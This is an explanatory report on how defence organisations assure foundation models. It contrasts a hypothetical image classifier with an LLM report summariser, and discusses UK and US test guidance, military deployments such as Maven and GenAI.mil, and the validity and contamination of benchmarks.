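# Foundation models and their implications for defence AI assurance

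## What are foundation models, and what is assurance in defence?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. The most familiar examples are the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. LLMs work mainly by predicting and producing text. Armed forces now use such models for office work, intelligence, planning and targeting support.

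Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use. Defence organisations were doing this for aircraft, vehicles and software long before foundation models existed. The vocabulary they developed also applies to these models, though some terms now need to be used more carefully.

### How developers make and adapt a foundation model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for "any model that is trained on broad data" and that developers can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Size is not part of the definition, although in practice the models are very large. The Stanford group rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides how unfinished these models are, whereas "foundation" implies that other people still have to build on them.

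Developers begin building a foundation model with pretraining. They collect a huge body of material, mostly text and code for an LLM, and set the model a task whose answers are already in the material. BERT, a 2018 Google language model, had to predict a missing word from the words around it, while the GPT models had to predict the next word from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the predicted word with the real one and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real word more likely next time. Researchers call this method self-supervised learning. It can use so much data because nobody has to label the material by hand, whereas the cost of human annotation limits how much data older methods can use.

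GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, and this increase in scale produced an ability that OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor foreseen. A user could describe a new task in ordinary language and get a passable result. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from training rather than being written in by engineers. They also describe homogenization, in which many applications rely on the same few models because each model can serve many purposes. Each application then inherits the flaws of the model it is built on. In 2021 they thought it impossible to tell whether these models were trustworthy. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) still describes evaluating the most advanced models as an open problem for the companies that build them.

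After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do both in post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then have it generate its own answers, score these with human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot's polite tone, its refusals and much of its skill at long reasoning come from this stage. The supplier normally carries out both pretraining and post-training, and a defence customer receives the resulting model.

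Adaptation is the customer's part, or its contractor's. Take an invented case. The staff of an army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, wants an LLM to summarise the reports that come in from its units in the field. It has four means of adapting the model, and it can combine them:

- Prompting: the staff writes instructions ("one page, most urgent items first, give the time of each report"), and the software sends them to the model along with the reports. The parameters stay as they were.
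- Fine-tuning: a contractor trains the model further on, say, several thousand old reports and the summaries that officers wrote of them. The parameters change, so the result is strictly a different model. The Pentagon has plans of this sort on a much larger scale. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that regional computing centres would tune models to recognise equipment in the Indo-Pacific and to understand local dialects in signals intelligence from the Middle East, as Stanley (2026) set out in *Written Statement for the Record*.
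- Retrieval: a search program picks relevant passages out of a document store and adds them to the material that goes to the model. The brigade could supply its current list of units and place names this way and update the list every morning.
- Tools: software connects the model to other programs, such as a map service, a database or a messaging system, so that its output can start a search or send a request.

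Only fine-tuning changes the model itself, but any of the four can change its output. A test result therefore applies to the combination of model, prompt, documents and tools that the testers used.

Foundation models are not limited to text. One of the Stanford group's first examples, CLIP, learned from images and language together, and the group lists vision and robotic manipulation among the capabilities of foundation models. A geospatial model is a foundation model if its makers pretrain it on broad archives of satellite imagery and others then adapt it to map floods or spot construction at an airfield. A robotics model also qualifies if it learns from recordings of many machines doing many jobs before an engineer adapts it to one of those jobs. A network trained only to find ships in radar images is not a foundation model, however large it is.

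### Two invented systems

The brigade's summariser is easier to understand when compared with a kind of system that defence testers already know, such as a hypothetical image classifier. The classifier takes a drone picture of one vehicle and returns one of five labels (tank, infantry fighting vehicle, self-propelled gun, air-defence launcher, supply lorry) with a score between 0 and 1. Intelligence analysts use the labels to decide which pictures to look at first. The classifier is a task-specific model because its makers trained it from scratch on labelled pictures of those five types and tested it on that one job.

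The two classes can overlap. If the makers in the invented case had fine-tuned a general vision model on the same pictures, the classifier would do the same job, but it would be built on a foundation model and would inherit that model's flaws.

The summariser takes in all the reports from the past twelve hours. There might be forty, which soldiers typed in a hurry, full of abbreviations and sometimes contradicting one another. It produces a one-page summary for the commander's morning briefing, using a commercial LLM with a prompt and retrieval from the brigade's list of units and place names. Suppose a soldier reports that a bridge can carry lorries but not tanks, and the summary lists the bridge only as open. A tank company may take the wrong road. This is a material error, meaning one that could change a decision based on the output. Misspelling the name of a village that everybody on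 the staff still recognises is also an error, but it hardly matters.

### Claims, evidence and argument

In 2021, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, published *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide for non-specialists. It defines assurance as a compelling case, but not a guarantee, that a system or algorithm is trustworthy. Engineers set out this case in writing as an assurance case, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines in its *Annexe 5* as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The best-established kind is the safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, based on rigorous evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case for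 one setting does not show that the system is safe enough to use in another.

In Richard and colleagues' account, the claims are what must be true for people to accept the system for its intended use, the evidence is what testers and users have observed, and the argument is the reason observations under particular conditions support a claim about the system in the field.

For the classifier, the claim might be that it names the vehicle type correctly in at least 95 of every 100 daylight drone pictures over open country. The evidence is a trial on 2,000 pictures not used in training, of which it labelled 1,940, or 97 per cent, correctly. The testers must then argue that those pictures resemble the ones the drones will send back, with the same camera and height, similar weather and camouflage, and a similar mix of vehicles. If the test pictures were taken in summer and the unit deploys in snow,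 the 97 per cent result is still true but no longer supports the claim.

An assurance case needs all of its parts. Claims without evidence give unfounded confidence, while evidence without claims satisfies a procedure but informs nobody. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case with claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because it looks like assurance from the outside. For the summariser, even the claim takes some work to write. "Contains no material error" is better than "summarises reports well", which nobody could check, but it leaves open who decides what is material.

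Process evidence covers how the developers built the system, what data they used and what standards they followed, while product evidence covers how the finished system behaves. Dstl wants an assurance case to include both. It also wants testers to try to make the system fail, and says that a team that finds no unfavourable evidence has probably not looked hard enough. For a commercial LLM, the supplier holds most of the process evidence.

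The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. Dstl treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences would be, and also considers exposure, which is how many copies of the system are in use and for how long. A type of airliner that flies in large numbers for decades needs far more assurance than a handful of machines on a brief trial.

Defence organisations also separate testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testers generate data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. The fielding authority, which is usually outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. In the classifier's case, the testers report a score of 97 per cent. The evaluators find that this clears the 95 per cent threshold, but that most of the mistakes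 are air-defence launchers labelled as lorries, which is about the worst mistake for staff planning a pilot's mission. The fielding authority might refuse the classifier, or might accept it because the alternative is exhausted analysts who miss more launchers. Urgent need can be a good reason to field a system on limited evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

Usage varies a little, but Dstl defines a test as a pass-or-fail check of a single function, and an evaluation as a combination of several tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. In its guide, Dstl also distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what the user needs. Both are necessary because the summariser could pass verification by keeping every summary to one page, in the right order and with all the times correct, yet leave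 out the one fact the commander needed.

### Model, agent and deployed system

An assurance claim also needs a defined subject. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels. The model interprets inputs and selects actions. An agent combines a model with memory, tools and a control loop, which is software that feeds each result back to the model so that it can take a series of steps towards a goal. The deployed system is the agent in its organisational setting, including the operators.

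In the brigade, the model is the LLM as the supplier delivers it. The simple summariser contains no agent, because it only turns reports into a one-page summary. It would contain one if a contractor added software that let the LLM look up a grid reference, ask a battalion for clarification and redraft the page when the reply arrived. The deployed system includes all of this, along with the duty officer who checks the page, the ten minutes she has to check it, and the commander, who tends to read only the top half.

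Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the level above. An agent inherits the limitations of its model, and the software around the model may contain their effects without removing them. Agents also bring their own testing problems. "The LLM is accurate", "the summariser is accurate" and "the commander gets an accurate picture" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, writing that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a foundation model that might be used anywhere.

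### Present military use, from low consequence to high

The most widespread military use of foundation models is ordinary office work, such as filling in travel forms. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, with ChatGPT intended for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

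Use has grown quickly, though the counts do not agree. In May, Stanley put the number of users at 1.2 million. In September, another senior official said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher weekly figure. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in, so the officials were presumably counting different things.

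The Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT's security before approving it for use, as Tucker noted in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and all three chatbots are authorised for sensitive but unclassified data. That authorisation supports a claim about confidentiality, but it has no bearing on whether an answer about travel allowances is right.

For most of this work a wrong answer wastes somebody's afternoon, but for some of it the consequences could be more serious. Staff have used the portal to build tens of thousands of small applications, which the Pentagon calls agents, although some look more like chatbots with a document store attached. Stanley told Congress that some search the US legal code and others give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A soldier asking whether a building has protected status uses the same portal as a clerk with an expenses claim.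 How much an error matters depends on the use, and a label such as "office tool" is not enough to judge that. Dstl's point about exposure also applies here, because even a small error rate across two million users produces a large number of errors. Harper reports that the Pentagon also intends to extend such models to its secret and top secret networks.

British work on wargames is a step more consequential, because the lessons analysts draw from a game can influence plans. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, from July 2025, describes six months of research with the engineering firm Frazer-Nash. The game was Command: Modern Operations, a simulation that produces large volumes of complex data at the end of each scenario. The team ran an LLM locally to keep the data private and under its control, and used retrieval to supply the model with the game's output, so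 that an analyst could ask what had decided a battle at sea, on land and in the air. They tested a set of use cases in two phases and built a tool to measure the accuracy and reliability of the answers. Dstl concluded that LLMs can help with this work "if used in the right way", but its public summary gives no accuracy figure. Accuracy is also easier to measure in a simulation, which records which ship sank and when, than with real field reports, which come with no such record.

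Much more depends on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains how it works. Maven combines many data feeds on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, similar to the invented classifier, mark possible targets in drone and satellite video, and people review the labels. A user can then compare the available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result. LLMs, a later addition, let analysts ask questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Until 2026 the LLM in Maven was Anthropic's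 Claude.

The United States used this combination in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Stanley told Congress in May that the total had passed 13,000. Accounts differ on how much the LLM contributed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS credits the first-day total to the platform as a whole and notes only that press reports highlighted Claude's use. It also cites an anonymous official's estimate that LLMs speed up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

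All of these figures measure speed or volume. A count of targets struck cannot establish that the technology works, although Stanley told the committee that this was no longer the question. One would want to know how many of the 13,000 targets the system and its users had identified correctly, and neither Stanley nor CSIS gives a figure.

The model inside the platform has since changed. After a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That month Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar is well placed to know, but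 his company has a commercial interest in the replacement having gone smoothly. Maven's users rose from over 50,000 in Stanley's May testimony to more than 100,000 in September, by a count that Harper reported.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, goes further. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (an executive order has renamed the Pentagon the Department of War). The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is a real limit, but the agents still determine which options a commander with only seconds to decide chooses from. Tucker reported in *Agentic-AI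 tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist.

The department also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not name the criteria Agent Network would have to meet. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects that were due to give initial demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

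## Why do tests designed for task-specific models not carry over?

The Pentagon named no criteria for Agent Network, but the British armed forces have had written criteria for AI since the UK Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. The ministry calls the first part, a directive, its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to Dstl's *Supporting Resources*.

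The ministry's directive sets out one list of requirements for all AI, some compulsory ("must") and others recommended ("should"). It covers both hypothetical systems, the classifier and the summariser, because its examples include object recognition in surveillance and decision-support software. Common office tools are exempt if their outputs pose little risk. The ministry acknowledges that the directive in many ways describes an ideal end state. A team that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if it assesses and manages the added risk. The summariser's team would need to do this far more often than the classifier's.

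### The requirements applied to both systems

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement from what the system must do, to what the software must do, to how the code does it, to the test that checks it, and back again. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that machine learning often breaks this traceability at the "how" stage, because the model learned that part from data. The team must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

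For the requirement to tell launchers from lorries, the classifier's makers can produce the labelled pictures of both, the training method and the resulting error rate. The brigade cannot do the same for its summariser, because the LLM's supplier chose the data and the method before anybody thought of this use. The brigade can trace the requirement "mention any limit on a bridge's load" to a line in the prompt, but including an instruction does not show that the model will follow it.

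Each system also needs an operational design domain, meaning the declared conditions in which it should work and in which testers have shown that it does. The ministry reasons that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, or free of error inside it, so the people who own the risk must know where the domain ends. The team must define the operating context, set performance targets for it and limit the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function.

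The classifier's domain might be daylight, open country, four kinds of weather, ranges up to 2 kilometres and either of the drone's two cameras. The drone records the range and the camera, and anyone can see the light and weather, so the operators know when the classifier has left its domain. The summariser's domain might be "English-language reports from the brigade's own units over twelve hours". This is reasonable, but it leaves out most of what makes a set of reports hard to summarise, such as a contradiction between two of them or an abbreviation that only one battalion uses, and no instrument measures those things.

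The ministry recommends that teams show their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For an LLM, only the data that belongs to the brigade (the list of units and the example reports) is open to inspection. The rest belongs to the supplier.

| Property | Classifier | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the intended behaviour | Pictures come from the same kind of drone at the same heights | The brigade can choose relevant examples, but most pretraining text has nothing to do with field reports |
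| Complete across the likely inputs | Pictures cover every weather state, range and camera in the domain | Nobody can list everything soldiers may need to report |
| Balanced for the model's purpose | The makers add launchers, which are rare, so that the model learns them | The supplier had no single task in view, so there was nothing to balance the data for |
| Accurate | Analysts check the labels, and the cameras match those in service | The brigade can check its list of units but not the truth of the pretraining text |

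Access to the supplier's data would help in assessing its relevance and accuracy, but would not settle whether it is balanced, because balance depends on the task.

Developers train the model on one set of data and use a second set to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team then verifies the model on a third. The ministry requires the three sets to be separate and recommends that the team also collect the third separately where possible. The classifier's testers can do this by flying the drones over a different training area in a different month.

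Nobody in the brigade can search the LLM's pretraining data, which is too large for people to read and which the supplier of a closed model does not share. The model may have trained on the questions and answers of a published test, so a high score could reflect memorisation. Unpublished reports, such as the brigade's own old ones, avoid most of this problem, as long as the contractor has not already used them for fine-tuning.

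### Coverage, with a grid and without one

The ministry requires verification and validation across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and recommends that teams measure how much of the domain their tests cover. The classifier's testers can measure coverage by dividing the domain into 5 vehicle types, 4 weather states (clear, overcast, rain and snow), 3 ranges and 2 sensors (a colour camera and a thermal one), which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, or cells. With 50 images in each cell, the plan needs 6,000 images.

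The testers can now calculate coverage. If winter has not arrived and they have no thermal images in snow, 15 cells (5 types at 3 ranges) are empty and coverage is 105 out of 120, or 87.5 per cent. They can wait for snow or remove thermal images in snow from the declared domain.

The grid also exposes weak spots that an average would hide. Suppose the classifier mislabels half the launchers in snow at the longest range. Those 50 errors in the 100 images of two cells lower the overall score by only 0.8 percentage points. Cells of equal size do not match the real world, where lorries far outnumber launchers and snow may be rare. The testers can report each cell separately, then weight the cells by how often they expect each combination in service.

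Even this grid is incomplete. Adding three states of camouflage would triple it to 360 cells and 18,000 images, and it would still omit conditions such as a dirty lens. Carmakers have the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios in the original design. Many carmakers do this with classification trees, which split the possible inputs branch by branch, but the paper finds these too simple for a domain as complex as open traffic.

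Tests also leave gaps between the conditions they cover. Testers of aircraft and weapons rely on the design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a few test conditions and estimating performance between them. It assumes that performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why machine learning violates this assumption. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers can use physics to predict where that will happen. No theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur in machine learning, and a tiny change in the input can cause one. The guidebook concludes that these methods tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. A full grid is therefore weaker evidence for the classifier than it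 would be for an aircraft.

A tester drawing up a grid for the summariser can vary the number of reports, their length and the quality of the spelling, but none of these caused the error in the bridge example. The summary omitted the words "but not tanks", and whether those words matter depends on where the tanks are going, which may be stated in another report or in none. Any two reports may bear on each other in this way, and forty reports contain 780 pairs. Two reports with the same meaning but different wording can also lead to different summaries. Results on fifty examples in one cell of the grid are therefore a less reliable guide to the fifty-first than results on fifty pictures of a tank in rain are to the next such picture.

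Pictures, like reports, can vary in more ways than anyone could list. But the classifier discards nearly all of that variation to arrive at one of five answers, and engineers know from experience which conditions spoil a picture. The summariser has to preserve meaning, and nobody has a finite list of the meanings that soldiers may need to report. Many different pages could also be good summaries of the same reports, so judging the output is a separate problem.

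Researchers have proposed coverage measures for systems built on LLMs, which count things such as the tools and models tested. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines model coverage as the number of LLMs tested divided by the number the agent should support, so a team that tested two out of four scores 0.5. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of five such ratios, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Testers could use this measure to catch a contractor who planned to switch to an untested LLM. But they cannot measure coverage of soldiers' reports in the same way, because they cannot list reports that have not yet been written.

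Another approach drops the grid and weights test results by expected use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this at three levels, from broad domains down to single tasks. Lacking real usage data, the paper simulates it from four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A brigade could do better by taking the weights from the reports of its last exercise. The resulting score would describe how the model handles routine reports quite well, but how it handles the rare report that changes the plan would barely affect the score.

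### Inputs outside the domain, and fluent errors

The UK Ministry of Defence also requires teams to demonstrate that AI behaves safely when an input falls outside its domain. A classifier with only five labels, such as "lorry" and "launcher", has to assign one of them even to a school bus. Its developers can add a rule that returns "unknown" when the score is below, say, 0.8, and testers can try the rule on buses, tractors and pictures taken in fog. The model may still label a bus as a launcher with a score of 0.95, but the testers can count how often such errors happen.

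For the summariser, an input outside the domain might be a report from an allied unit in another language, or a description of a weapon that no soldier in the brigade has seen. The safe response would be to leave the item out of the summary and tell the duty officer to read the original. An LLM may well write a confident sentence about it instead, with no score to warn her. The ministry warns of this risk with generative AI (models that produce text, images or other media), saying that credible but incorrect output may mislead people into poor decisions.

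The classifier's wrong labels also look just like its right ones, but errors in the summary can take much longer to check. An analyst can compare a label with the picture in a few seconds, whereas an officer who doubts a sentence in the summary may have to go back through forty reports.

### Unspecified abilities and shared flaws

Test plans traditionally start from a specification. A classifier's specification is short and covers everything the system can do, but an LLM is not limited to the tasks in its specification. The US Department of Defense notes that, because of emergence, testers may have to find out which other tasks a model can or cannot do reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one.

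*Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) lists eight common tasks, including summarisation, answering questions and picking out names. Testers assess these for qualities such as correctness, fairness, security and robustness. The paper argues that methods that check a predictable program against fixed inputs and outputs may not be enough. If the brigade's summariser had a box for typing questions, an officer would eventually ask which road the tanks should take, and the LLM would probably answer, although nobody had tested it on routes.

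Shared flaws are harder to see in any single test. With GenAI.mil, a whole department shares one curated selection of models, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), which brings homogenization to the entire department. Suppose the brigade's summariser and the division's planning tool use the same LLM, and each misreads 3 per cent of bridge reports. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same report 9 times in 10,000. If the errors have the same cause, such as a load code that the LLM always gets wrong, both could be wrong 300 times in 10,000. An officer who compared the two tools on those reports would see that they agreed and be wrongly reassured.

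Each system could pass its own test without revealing a flaw it shares with other systems built on the same LLM. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider failures that cascade between connected systems, and it recommends identifying other sources of information wherever AI advises an operator. For foundation models, a source counts as separate only if it does not depend on the same LLM. One advantage of sharing a model is that testers who find a flaw in one system can warn everyone who uses that model.

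### What American guidance adds

The US Department of Defense is blunter than the British ministry about the limits of testing, stating in its February 2025 guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Such testing would need a describable range of operating conditions and reliable estimates between and beyond the test points, and machine learning has no theory to support those estimates.

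Its most useful advice is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be good enough for the average. For the worst case, the department recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail and use the result of each test to choose the next input. The brigade's testers might find that the summariser drops a load limit that comes at the end of a long report. They could then move the limit, lengthen the report and add a second bridge until they understood the fault. This method needs no grid, so it suits open text, but testers cannot tell from the resulting list of failures how many others remain.

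The guidebook contains little that is specific to generative AI. It describes the testing of generative models as "still in its infancy" and leaves the emerging issues to future releases. An early passage refers readers to a later section for ways to assess several kinds of model, including generative ones, but that section gives measures for regression, classification, clustering and reinforcement learning, and none for generated text.

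The classification measures fit the classifier well. Precision is the share of its "launcher" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real launchers that it finds. The department also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system cannot enter a dangerous state. Its example is a proof about a network of 10,000 artificial neurons, and it notes that LLMs are orders of magnitude larger. All of this is guidance, and OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, states on an undated page that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is not yet available.

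In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its own frameworks to build trust in AI-enabled systems (CDAO, 2024). The guidebook summarises them under four headings: the model, its users, its integration with other components, and operational testing. For the model, the test strategy depends on whether it learned by supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. Foundation models combine these, so the scheme does not exclude them, but it gives no method for testing open-ended output.

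The other three headings are more useful for the summariser because they depend less on what is inside the model. The part on users covers thirteen concepts, including whether people know the system's limits, whether they rely on it as much as its performance deserves, and whether they can still understand its information when the workload jumps. These questions suit a duty officer who has ten minutes to check a page. The part on integration advises testing a component alone and then adding it to the system in steps, so that testers can see which step introduced a fault. The brigade's testers could run the LLM first without retrieval, and then with the list of place names.

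CDAO wants operational testing to use realistic missions from early in development, with extra effort on edge cases and on conditions with little training data. The classifier's makers can identify those conditions by, for example, counting their pictures of launchers in snow, but a customer that has never seen an LLM's training data cannot tell which conditions the data covers poorly.

Two further efforts address generative AI directly. CDAO has issued a toolkit for leaders of generative AI projects, which takes much of its structure and content from the office's responsible AI toolkit of November 2023 and adds new or modified questions. The answers can provide process evidence that a team considered a risk, but somebody still has to measure the output. The second effort, a one-year contract reported by DefenseScoop (2024), came closer to measurement. Under it, Scale AI was to build a framework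 for testing LLMs on specific military tasks rather than on general ability. The work included test sets for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports, which is nearly the summariser's job.

### How much a bounded use restores

Methods designed for task-specific models may still carry over to an LLM if its task is specified. Khlaaf (2023) argued along these lines in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Most assessments audit a model's general properties without specifying where it will be used, and without a defined operating envelope, a general model has so many possible applications that its risks are intractable. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, applying it to one chosen application and assessing the hazards there.

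The brigade can restrict the system considerably. It can remove the box for typing questions, fix the version of the LLM and the prompt, and accept only English-language reports from its own units, submitted on a standard form with a space for remarks, up to sixty in twelve hours. It can also require every line of the summary to cite a report number. Ordinary software can enforce most of these limits, and testers can check that software in the usual way.

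Testers can even build a grid, by writing sets of reports with known facts planted in them. Suppose the grid covers 8 kinds of event (such as a damaged bridge, a minefield or a casualty), 3 situations (one report, two that agree, two that conflict) and 2 places for the fact (a set field or the remarks). This gives 48 cells, and at 50 facts per cell the test needs 2,400 facts. With six facts in each set of 40 reports, that takes 400 sets, or 16,000 reports. This is more work than a test with 6,000 images, but a defence ministry could do it.

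The share of planted facts that reach the summary correctly measures recall, much as the share of launchers detected does. Because the testers wrote the reports, they know what is true and so have independent verification data. They can also give the same sets of reports to staff officers and compare their summaries with the model's. This comparison would supply evidence for an argument the UK Ministry of Defence accepts, that AI adds no more risk than the human work it replaces.

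The plan still misses several things. Planted facts reveal omissions and distortions, but no cell tests whether the LLM invents something, such as a minefield that no report mentions. The rule about citing reports makes inventions easier to catch, but somebody has to look up the citations. The plan also covers only the eight kinds of event that the testers thought of, and an enemy has good reason to try something else. The limits apply more to the form of the input than to its content. Software can enforce the limit of sixty reports, but it cannot reliably recognise when a report describes something new. The monitoring that the ministry requires to ensure that a system stays within its domain can therefore be only partial for the summariser.

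Tests designed for task-specific models work best when the set of possible outputs is fixed, even if testers cannot inspect the model. In one scenario from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, small drones search disaster sites. Software turns the operators' speech into text, and an LLM inside the drone turns the text into commands. The agency buying the drones knows nothing about the LLM and cannot change it. Yet a drone has a limited set of commands, so testers can mark each one right or wrong, much as they would a vehicle label. Only the input, the operators' phrasing, remains open-ended. In another scenario, an application completes internal documents that contain fixed fields, short passages and long blocks of free text. Testers can check the fixed fields against the records, but checking gets harder as the passages get longer.

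The approach helps least with a general chatbot, because its users choose the task after testing is over. Nobody will write a test report for each of the 16,000 small applications that GenAI.mil's users have built. An application that fills in travel forms doesn't need one, but one that advises soldiers on the law of armed conflict needs a declared domain and its own test plan, regardless of which tests the underlying chatbot has passed.

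## What does a test score show about a military task?

The LLM behind a military application usually comes with its supplier's scores on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science or reading. Suppose the contractor for the brigade's summariser proposes a newer LLM that scores 94 per cent on a well-known reading benchmark, five points more than the current one. The brigade wants to know whether the new LLM will omit fewer load limits from its summaries. The higher score is some evidence that it will, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the benchmark measures.

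### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to LLM benchmarks. In the paper's terms, a benchmark starts from a phenomenon, the ability of interest. A task should call on that ability, a metric scores the answers, and the benchmark's makers use the scores to support a claim about the phenomenon. A weakness in any of these steps weakens the claim.

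Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems, as their worked example. The phenomenon to be measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly. A model has to understand the story, work out the steps and do the sums, so a wrong answer may reflect poor reading or poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for performance on school maths, but are more cautious when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

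The brigade has to infer more from its test score. Suppose its reading benchmark gives the LLM a paragraph from an encyclopaedia and a question, and counts exact matches. A score of 94 per cent is then good evidence that the LLM can find a stated fact when asked for it. But when the LLM summarises forty hurried reports, nobody asks it a question. It has to pick out "not tanks" as something the commander needs, and the benchmark doesn't test that ability.

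Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found at least one weakness in almost all of them. About 78 per cent defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 32 per cent compared the models with people, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The scoring in 81 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching, which is unsuitable for summaries because they have no single correct version. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

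The choice of questions also affects what a score shows. AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. A test based on reports from a training exercise could mislead the brigade in the same way if instructors wrote the reports at a desk, in full sentences.

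### Contamination and saturation

Contamination, in which test questions or material close to them influence a model's training, can also raise a score without any gain in the ability being tested. Suppose the reading benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the new LLM's training data contained 300 of them with their answers. If the LLM gets all 300 right, and 640 of the other 700, it scores 94 per cent. On the 700 questions it has not seen, it scores only 91 per cent, which removes more than half of its lead over the present LLM.

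A benchmark can lose its value even if nobody leaks a question. Developers try many methods and keep the ones that raise the score, so over time their methods become tailored to that benchmark. Bean and colleagues treat this as effectively contamination, and note that it can happen even when developers act in good faith. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them. The usual precautions are to hold some questions back, generate new ones, and put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can search their training data for it.

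In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled a platform that addresses part of this problem. Its AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Test data that NIST does not release cannot end up in a supplier's training set. How much a good grade shows about a model's performance in a brigade depends on how closely the selected areas match the brigade's work.

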